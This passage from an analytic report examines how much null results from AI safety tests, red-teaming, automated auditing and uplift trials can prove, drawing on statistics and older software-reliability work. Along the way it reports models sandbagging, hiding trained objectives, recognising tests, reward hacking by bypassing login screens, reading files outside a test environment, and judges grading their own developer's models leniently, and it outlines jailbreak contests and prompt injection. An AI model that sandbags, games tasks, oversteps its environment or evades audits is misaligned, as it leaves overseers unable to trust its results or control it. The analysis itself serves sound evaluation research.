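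Doctors have often overlooked how weak the evidence from a negative result can be. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If one treatment had been better by a worthwhile amount, the trial would have had a 5% chance of showing it. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were consistent with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

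An AI developer can make the same mistake when it compares a new model with an old one and finds no significant change. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and the other to 0.5%. Kaur calculates that a developer testing both on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would have only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to raise that chance to 80%.

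Judged by its likelihood ratio, a search that had little chance of success is hardly worth citing when it finds nothing. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* defends citing such searches, using the example of geologists who study the distant past. They seldom expect to find traces of an event even if it happened, yet they treat missing traces as evidence. Brewer defends this practice because it leads them to investigate related assumptions. For an AI developer, those assumptions would include whether the testers had the right tools and whether the model could tell that it was in a test. Brewer's argument is a good reason to investigate further after a search finds nothing, but it gives a developer little reason to release the model.

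### The rule of three

A null result from repeated trials also sets an upper limit on how often the harm occurs. Suppose the model causes the harm with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

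n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 prompts, the rule gives 3/520, or about 0.58%. The exact calculation gives 0.57%, the bound of one in 174 in Kaur's earlier example.

The 95% confidence attached to this bound means that if the true rate were above it, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. Even at the bound, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 174 times would give about 5,700 of them in a million. To lower the bound tenfold, the developer needs ten times as many prompts.

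### Harms too rare for an affordable test

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to work out how large a test must be. The calculation compares a dangerous model, which causes the harm at rate p, with an acceptable one, which causes it at a fraction r of that rate. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the likelihood ratio is:

((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^n

To bring the ratio down to a target τ, the developer needs approximately:

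n ≈ −ln τ / (p × (1 − r))

Suppose the acceptable model causes harm half as often as the dangerous one. If the dangerous model causes harm on one prompt in 100, the developer needs 138 prompts with no harm to halve the odds that its model is the dangerous one, and 458 to cut those odds tenfold. If the dangerous model causes harm on one prompt in 1,000, the developer needs 1,386 and 4,602.

A developer that starts with a 20% belief that its model is dangerous can work out how many prompts it needs to test before release. In the earlier example, a wrong release was 100 times as bad as a delay, so the belief has to fall to about 1%, which requires a likelihood ratio of 0.04. That takes about 640 clean prompts if a dangerous model would misbehave on one prompt in 100, and 64,000 if it would misbehave on one in 10,000.

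Kaur also calculates the chance of false certification, meaning that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful outputs at all during the test:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
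| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. It would almost certainly catch a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, but it would have about an 80% chance of missing one that occurs once in 10,000.

However many prompts a test uses, a clean result can't reduce the odds of danger by a given amount if the harm is rare enough. Suppose a test uses 100,000 independent prompts to distinguish a dangerous model from an acceptable one that causes harm half as often. A clean result can't halve the odds of danger if the dangerous model's harm rate is below about one in 72,000, and it can't cut them a hundredfold if the rate is below about one in 11,000. A harm that occurs once in 72,000 conversations would occur about 140 times a day in a product with 10 million daily conversations.

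The boundary depends on Kaur's assumptions. A company that paid for a million prompts could lower it tenfold. The developer can also count a more common event, for example by having the grader flag partial instructions for a weapon as well as complete ones. A clean result is then more informative, provided the developer has reason to think that a model dangerous enough to give complete instructions would probably also give partial ones during testing.

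Kaur's calculation also shows that a clean result is sometimes stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong when the dangerous model's rate of harmful answers is about one in 750. If that rate is one in 100, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong. A single harmful answer is then evidence for the acceptable model, because the dangerous model would give about five on average and the acceptable model between two and three.

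This reasoning applies when the developer wants to know how often a harm occurs. If the developer wants to know whether the model can produce the harm at all, one reproducible example is nearly conclusive. The first such example in an untested category is therefore far more informative than a long run of clean results.

### From test prompts to real use

The calculations so far assume that every prompt is a separate trial. To allow for prompts that are versions of the same request, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by:

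1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ measures how closely the responses within a group agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical responses. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 and ρ is only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The test set then provides about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts. By the rule of three, finding no harmful responses puts an upper bound of about 2% on the harm rate, instead of 0.57%. Kaur notes that this is an approximation and recommends modeling the grouping statistically to get a formal bound.

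Even independent test prompts show only how the model responds to similar prompts. Suppose a chatbot manipulates people only in conversations of more than 50 messages, and every test conversation is shorter. The developer could run a million tests without seeing any manipulation, even if the chatbot manipulated everyone whose conversation went past 50 messages.

To draw conclusions about real use, the developer needs a linking assumption, which connects the test prompts to what people will actually ask. For example, it might assume that no type of conversation is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test. The harm rate in real use would then be at most ten times the rate in the test, so a clean result on 520 prompts would limit it to about 5.7%. If the test leaves out some type of conversation, this limit doesn't apply.

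Kaur measured how closely two popular test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real requests from users of public chatbots. On a scale of word similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real requests. A second method gave almost the same result. This shows that the test sets don't represent ordinary use, but their designers wanted them to represent attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

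A linking assumption is especially hard to defend for an untested category. A developer that doesn't know which situations lead a model to undermine safeguards can't know whether its tests included enough of those situations.

### One red-team campaign

Red-teamers adapt each attempt to the model's last response, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. Its value as evidence depends on how often it would succeed against a dangerous model and how often it would seem to succeed against a safe one. A false success can occur if the testers misread a harmless response or draw out something too minor to matter.

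The table shows how a developer should update a 20% belief in danger:

| Success against dangerous models | Success against safe models | Belief if the campaign finds nothing | Belief if it finds harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 30% | 10% | 16% | 43% |
| 90% | 85% | 14% | 21% |

In the top row, 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones would get through the campaign, so the likelihood ratio is 1:9. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall from 1:4 to 1:36, or a probability of 2.7%. If the campaign would catch only 30% of dangerous models, the ratio is 70:90, and the probability of danger hardly changes. The bottom row describes testers who find something wrong with almost every model, safe or dangerous, so the developer learns little from either result despite the testers' high success rate.

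Kaur calculates that one null result from the campaign in the top row is as strong evidence as roughly 4,400 fixed prompts with no harmful answers, if the dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and the acceptable one half as often. That null result alone would not lower the belief that the model is dangerous to the 1% in the release rule above. A second independent campaign that also found nothing would lower it to 0.3%.

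To learn how often a campaign catches dangerous models, the developer needs to run it repeatedly on a positive control, a model already known to be dangerous. If ten campaigns all succeed, the exact version of the rule of three shows only that the miss rate is probably below 26%. At a 26% miss rate, a null result would lower the 20% belief to 6.7% instead of 2.7%. To show with 95% confidence that the campaign catches the control at least 90% of the time, the developer would need 29 successes in a row. Few developers would pay for 29 expert campaigns against such a model, though they could afford automated ones.

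The control also has to resemble the danger. Researchers might train a model to weaken monitoring code whenever it sees a certain phrase, and red-teamers might catch it easily. But a model that learned on its own to weaken monitoring code, and did so only when it expected to go undetected, could be much harder to catch.

Untested categories often have no positive control, so the developer has to guess how often its search would catch a dangerous model. Suppose it considers 90% and 30% equally likely. A null result then lowers its belief that the model is dangerous to 10%. A second null result from the same team lowers it only to 7.2%, because if the team's methods would miss 70% of dangerous models the first time, they would miss 70% the second time too. Treating the two campaigns as unrelated would give 4.7%. The developer would learn more by building a positive control or hiring a team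 with different methods.

A model's ability to recognise tests further limits what a search can prove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would recognise every test and behave well. At least 10% of dangerous models would then pass no matter how many campaigns the developer runs, so the developer's belief that its model is dangerous can't fall below 2.4%, or below 11% if the chance is 50%. Kaur makes a similar argument about a model that adopts a single strategy once it suspects a test, since every later result then depends on that strategy. A positive control that doesn't hide its behaviour would make the campaign look more reliable than it is.

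### Limits from older engineering

Engineers met these problems long before language models, when they began to put software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for some time without failing. For an observer with no earlier opinion about how reliable it is, the chance that it runs for a further time t is:

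time already run ÷ (time already run + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The observer would have to watch the program run without a failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before giving it even a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

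A shorter test can be enough if there are already good reasons to trust the program. However, Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must have believed almost as much before the test. The test then adds very little. Similarly, a developer that releases a model after a few weeks of internal use without incident must get most of its confidence from somewhere else.

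A good record with earlier products doesn't help much either. If a company's methods have succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about them, the chance that they succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten releases without a serious incident, the next release would still have a 1 in 12 chance of causing one. Even this estimate assumes that the releases are alike, but AI developers build each new model to do things the last one couldn't.

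Finding and fixing faults becomes less productive as testing continues, because the common faults appear first. In one set of data on a military-style command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long period without failures before they can trust the repaired program. Developers who retrain a model after red-teamers find a problem are in a similar position, because the earlier searches that found nothing were done on a different version.

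The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would reduce this to 114 years.

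They found one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and each input can be tested quickly, engineers can fit many years of use into a short test. For a system that handles one input a month, with tests that take a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would cover more than a million years of use. Chatbot developers have some of this advantage because they can run thousands of short conversations at once. They have much less of it when testing an agent that works on a task for several days, since each test may take as long as the real task.

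According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Aviation regulators certified software on the basis of good design practice and documentation, without requiring a figure for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this falls far short of the assurance needed. The British nuclear industry instead had a guideline against assuming that a plant's safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Designers who needed a safer plant had to add separate protection. This is the better precedent for an untested category of risk, because the designers plan for the software to fail. An AI developer could likewise assume that its model will sometimes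 try to get around a restriction, and make sure a separate barrier stops it.

### Failures of a kind not yet seen

Developers who have seen some cases of a harm can estimate how many kinds they have missed. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this from their wartime work on codes, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of cases

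Suppose a developer finds 400 cases in which its agent got around a restriction, and sorts them into 30 methods. If ten of the methods appear only once, the chance that the next case involves a new method is about 10/400, or 2.5%. Safeguards that stopped all 30 known methods would still miss about 2.5% of attempts. If every method had appeared many times, the developer would have better reason to think it had seen nearly all the common ones.

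The estimate assumes that later cases come from the same conditions as earlier ones, which is doubtful here because an agent that finds the known methods blocked may look for others. The estimate also doesn't show how serious the new methods are, so the one in 40 could include the only method that does real damage. And it depends on reviewers recognising the cases. If no method appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but new methods could still appear. If the developer has seen no cases at all, the estimate can't be calculated.

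### Forecasting rare behaviour

Since 2025, researchers have tried to get more information from each question in a test. If the model gives no harmful answers, the test records only that. But a model's answers are partly random, so a question it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. If researchers can estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each question, they can see which questions came close to getting one.

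Jones and colleagues predict the risk in a large set of questions using only the ten highest probabilities in a small sample. They transform each probability p into −log(−log p). On this scale, the highest value in a sample rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they can extend the line to a much larger set.

When Jones and colleagues predicted how risky the riskiest question in a larger set would be, 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole sample. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

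The larger sets in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the samples. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of questions, but nobody can easily check this before a release. The line depends on only ten points, so a few unusual questions can change it. The method also relies on the linking assumption that the test questions are of the same kind as the later ones. Attackers who change their questions after seeing the model's answers would violate it.

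A few attempts at each request can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Estimating each probability by brute force in this way can take a lot of compute.

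That is more than three million answers from each model, far above the budget of 100,000 in Kaur's example. But the answers cover only 313 requests, so they provide much less evidence about other requests than answers to three million independent prompts would.

Angell and colleagues matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They created an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. This version produced such answers often, and the researchers weighted each one down by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer once in ten attempts, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give it. The original's rate is then about one in 10,000. The method could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

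The estimates also changed greatly with the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for one of the rewritten versions it was 19%. Finding no harmful answers to one wording is therefore weak evidence about what users will see, even if the developer repeats the question thousands of times.

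The researchers could predict the riskiest of the unseen requests from their estimates for 30% of the rewritten ones. This test was favourable because they split the rewritten requests at random, so versions of the same original could fall on both sides. They also studied single questions and models that don't reason at length before answering, so the results may not carry over to agents. The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers don't.

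These forecasts are most useful when a developer can already recognise the harm but it is too rare to measure directly. Both methods still need a reliable way to judge which answers are harmful, and untested categories often lack one.

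## Whether expert red-teaming and automated auditing can replace a test set

OpenAI looked for dangers in GPT-4 before anyone had tests for most of them. In August 2022, about seven months before the release, it began recruiting outside experts to attack early versions of the model. More than 50 took part, from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. They found, among other things, that GPT-4 could gather public but hard-to-find information about weapons and explain it to a non-expert, which would save an attacker time.

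The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, looked into whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. No established test existed, so the centre improvised tasks, and the model did badly on them. However, the centre could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and it never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI admitted that its testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced what they looked for. Evaluators still struggle with access and recruitment, although their methods have become much more systematic.

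### From a threat model to a repeatable test

Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it, and has no test for this. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write a threat model. For example, someone talks to the chatbot every night, the chatbot encourages him to confide in it instead of his friends, and he gradually stops seeing them. This tells the testers that they need conversations spread over weeks.
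2. Recruit people who know the harm, such as therapists and former heavy users of companion apps.
3. Give them suitable access. Here they need the chatbot's memory feature, because the harm builds up from one conversation to the next.
4. Let them probe freely and follow up anything odd.
5. Record every attempt, including the ones that found nothing. Otherwise nobody can tell whether three alarming conversations came from ten attempts or 10,000.
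6. Ask other testers to reproduce each finding from a written description, on both the new model and an older one.
7. Turn the finding into a set of scenarios with a scoring rule, and run it on every later model.

Developers and outside testers often disagree about access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, and in November 2026 the company announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

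To find out what a model can do, rather than what it will agree to do, testers need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Anthropic gave one to most of the people who tested Mythos 5.1 for biological and chemical risks. It was an earlier snapshot of the model, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

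### Drawing out what a model can do

A model that fails a task once may only have needed better instructions, so capability elicitation usually starts with simple changes such as rewording the task. If these don't work, evaluators can fine-tune the model on examples of the task done well.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model hides during testing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and two partner organisations studied models that their co-workers had trained to sandbag, which meant doing badly on certain exams unless the question contained a password. Rewording the questions did not reliably restore the hidden ability, but fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored it in every sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags without having been trained to might be harder to fix.

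Training worked only when the correct answer came from the kind of task on which the models were sandbagging. This makes the method hard to use in an untested category, where the developer may have no correct example to train on. To draw out a model's full ability to undermine safeguards, for example, someone would first have to write a competent piece of sabotage. The developer might manage that for one part of the job, such as hiding a fault in a program, but still have no example of the whole job.

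Elicitation with older models can also miss what a newer model will do. Anthropic checks its training tasks for loopholes that would let a model cheat, but it missed some because it ran the checks with older, less capable models. It has since found that weaker models discover more of the loopholes when given much more computing power.

### Trials of how much a model helps people

Expert testers can judge that a model would help an attacker, and a controlled trial can measure how much. The developer recruits people who lack the relevant skill and randomly gives half of them the model and the other half only the internet. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, and graders score the results without knowing who had the model. The difference between the groups' scores is called uplift. Anthropic ran this kind of trial with Claude Opus 4, although participants wrote plans without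 carrying them out.

These trials need a lot of people. Suppose 10% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 20% would succeed with the model. The developer would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with 20 in each group would usually miss it.

Uplift trials suit some untested risk categories well. A developer could measure persuasion by asking people's opinions, letting half of them discuss the subject with the model, and asking again a month later. Unlike Anthropic's manipulation test, this trial would measure the effect on real people. But an uplift trial can't measure the risk that a model will sabotage its developer on its own, because the model isn't helping anyone in that case.

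Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes a cheaper exercise that the company ran with Frontier Design Group. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise.

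Five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. If specialists and generalists were equally good, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten, so no ranking of the teams could have shown a clear difference. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but there was no group without the model to test this.

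### Expert panels and public contests in 2026

For the same card, Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model. The specialists rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

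The split among the chemists is hard to interpret because each expert rated scenarios he had developed himself. His score therefore reflects his skill with the model as well as the model's knowledge. The chemist who gave a 0 may have asked harder questions or been worse at getting answers. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by having the experts exchange problems and rate the model's help again.

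Comparing Mythos 5.1 with the previous model, Mythos 5, doesn't establish its biological risk either, because the risk of Mythos 5 was already uncertain. Biologists who had tested both rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than Mythos 5. But when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its judgement of that model's biological risk much less clear than for earlier models.

The results depend heavily on who does the testing. The experts' scenarios were largely feasible, but graders found the plans from a similar exercise by Anthropic's own science fellows only marginally feasible. The model made mistakes, such as giving quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten, and presented guesses as figures. People who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Developers therefore need to recruit novices to find out what a novice could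 do, and experts if they are worried about a well-funded laboratory.

Public contests recruit many more people. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that a contest in November 2026 had 4,508 participants. They sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

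Only 1,179 of the contest's participants, about a quarter, found a break. A team of three participants picked at random would have had a 40% chance of including nobody who succeeded. Many of the others may have tried only briefly, and a developer would choose its testers more carefully, but the figures are still a reason to distrust a small panel that finds nothing. A contest can replace a list of prompts, but it still needs a definition of the harm to determine what counts as a break.

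### AI agents that audit other models

Expert time is expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models to probe other models. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that does this. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, such as an office assistant that discovers fraud. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates the results of any tool calls, and adapts to what the target model does. A judge model scores the finished conversation for signs of misbehaviour. In the first published run, with 111 scenarios and 14 leading models, Petri elicited deception, attempts to subvert oversight, and cooperation with misuse.

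Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 scenarios. Two auditors each ran every scenario once, producing 362 conversations per tested model, and three judges scored each conversation. Petri is now a major part of the AI Security Institute's testing of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see the tool's results as independent of any AI company.

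Anthropic's internal audit of Mythos 5.1 was much larger, with about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. In some sessions the model worked on real, isolated computers with copies of Anthropic's own code. The audit found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse on misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Opus 5, but better than Mythos 5.

An automated audit can show that one model is worse than another, but not that either is safe enough. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on the choice of scenarios. Adding a hundred scenarios that rarely provoke misbehaviour would lower a model's average misbehaviour score without changing how it behaves.

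The judge may also be biased. In this audit, Mythos 5 served as the judge and as one of the two investigators, so a weakness shared by Anthropic's models could go unnoticed. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 graded conversations slightly more leniently when the researchers told it that Claude had written them. This leniency could skew the results if Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to judge its successors.

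### How often auditors find a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether people or AI agents who weren't told about it can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams discovered the objective. The team that failed could only send the model questions, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

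*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models, because a single model can't show how auditors would do on other flaws. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring one country's interests, in four models using different training methods. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess was right.

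Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors five models, two that sandbagged and three that didn't, and asked them to say which were which. The model builders had given some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives.

| Exercise | Auditors and access | Success at finding flaws | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams, three with access to the model's internal workings and training data | 3 of 4 teams | None included |
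| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | An AI agent that could hold conversations with the model | 35.5% of runs | None included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | The same agent, with a helper model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% of runs | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues | One human team with 160 working hours, able to question the models and read their internal activity | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |

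The AI agent's results are too weak to support much of a safety claim. Even if an agent that finds 58% of flaws never raised a false alarm, a clean report from it would reduce the odds of a flaw by only 58%. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stricter training against confessing. With these models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and current models would probably do better. But nobody knows which of the 56 models most resembles one that has developed a flaw by accident.

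Some of the planted flaws may also have been too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The researchers' own method, which fine-tunes a limited number of a model's parameters, then worked on all seven. The check shows that evaluators need to test a positive control before they rely on it. It used Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the one behind the results in the table, so it doesn't show that those results are wrong.

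False alarms are the more neglected problem. An agent that succeeds with one correct guess out of ten may leave the developer with nine false leads and no indication of which guess to believe. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, the human team's flags carried no useful information, and the team would have held back three harmless models and approved one that was hiding its abilities.

The test was hard because the harmless habits that confused the team were there on purpose, but real models have many odd habits too. Five models are also too few for a reliable rate. When Taylor and colleagues gave the team another 80 hours and let it fine-tune the models, the team identified the sandbagging model it had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning had also improved the scores of some clean models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

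For some decisions, a developer can fine-tune every model before a test and use the higher score, without finding out whether the model was sandbagging. No similar method exists for a hidden tendency such as disloyalty, because there is no score to raise.

### What testers overlook

Testers tend to find what they are told to look for. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations that Petri had held with each model, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The agent asked about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of the runs it used them to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. With the summaries, the agent found models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs,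 down from 60.

Human testers presumably do the same. Specialists hired to test whether a model helps with weapons may barely notice that it is flattering them. If they notice something outside their instructions, the developer can still overrule them, as OpenAI did with testers of GPT-4o.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios to make them more believable and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic developed these changes from cases where a model mentioned the test in its reasoning, and it has no firm evidence on how much they help when a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

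As a side effect, greater realism made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models apparently failed to notice them. A model that doesn't notice a chance to cheat will look well behaved. Dish, an add-on for the third version of Petri, takes another approach and runs the tests with the same instructions and software that the model has in real use.

The scenarios also leave gaps. Anthropic lists several in its audit of Mythos 5.1: most sessions are in English, and few involve very long tasks or several AI agents working together. OpenAI's evaluations missed the behaviour of its long-running model on long tasks. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of the assessment, and Mythos 5 wrote that the list didn't mention the thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of sessions.

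### Problems that no list contained

Defenders of open-ended work can reply that a fixed test set would have missed far more, because it contains only the problems its writers thought of. A discovery during the training of Mythos 5.1 supports this argument. Anthropic staff reading training transcripts noticed that some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and that training rewarded it for guessing one.

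Anthropic then built new tasks without this fault to see whether the habit had spread. Every Claude model it tested tried to get past the login screen in every task, and Mythos 5.1 took more extreme measures in about 20% of them. When Anthropic inspected its computer-use training tasks more closely, it found that around half rewarded cheating or left room for it, and it removed those from future training until it could fix them. No test set had included any of this, but Anthropic could measure the behaviour once somebody had seen it.

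Outsiders find things that a developer's own staff miss. One of Anthropic's partners noticed that, in one of thousands of trials, the model had read files outside its test environment. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model had done the same thing unnoticed. The harm was minor, but the episode shows how evaluators can use a single strange case to decide what to search for.

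### Turning a finding into a test

Testers can now quickly build a test for a behaviour they can describe precisely. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates most of the process. The researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, if available, some examples. One model works out what the behaviour would look like and then invents scenarios that might bring it out. Another plays the user in each scenario, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. The test measures how often the score is 7 or higher.

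Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to build tests for four behaviours, including sabotage under instruction and self-preservation, and ran them on 16 models. Each test took only a few days to design and run. To check that the tool measured the right thing, they compared ordinary models with versions instructed to show ten unusual behaviours. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the behaviours, but not for self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. On 40 conversations that people had also scored, the best judge's ranking agreed closely with theirs (correlation 0.86).

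These models were following instructions and nothing led them to conceal the behaviour, so the check was much easier than finding a planted flaw. The results also depend on which model plays the user. For a model that became increasingly excitable during a conversation, the altered and ordinary versions differed by about one point when GPT-5 played the user and by about six when other models did. Even so, a developer can no longer easily excuse a missing test for a behaviour that it can describe and recognise in a conversation. A missing test is easier to excuse for harms that appear only over months or depend on how real people react.

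Gray Swan also selected 1,804 attacks from its red-teaming competitions for a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Models that were targeted in the competitions tend to do worse on this test, because participants designed the attacks to beat them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that weren't in the competitions.

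A test made from old attacks can give a misleading ranking of models. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker that improves with practice. Anthropic reported results from two versions of this attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, with the models running without Anthropic's special defences against such attacks. The older version succeeded in 9% of attempts against Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, and 3% against Opus 5. The newer version reversed the ranking, succeeding in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5.

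The product around the model is part of the explanation. A cybersecurity filter sent most of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8. A developer that relied on the old attacks would have misjudged which product was easier to attack. To keep a test useful, a developer has to keep commissioning new attacks after the test is finished.

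## How far expert judgement can stand in for measurement

Some harms are hard to test for, however skilled the testers are, because they take years to appear or have never happened. A developer can still estimate how likely such a harm is through expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for probabilities by a set procedure and combining their answers. The nuclear industry uses it for accidents too rare to estimate from past counts.

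### The Delphi method and Cooke's weights

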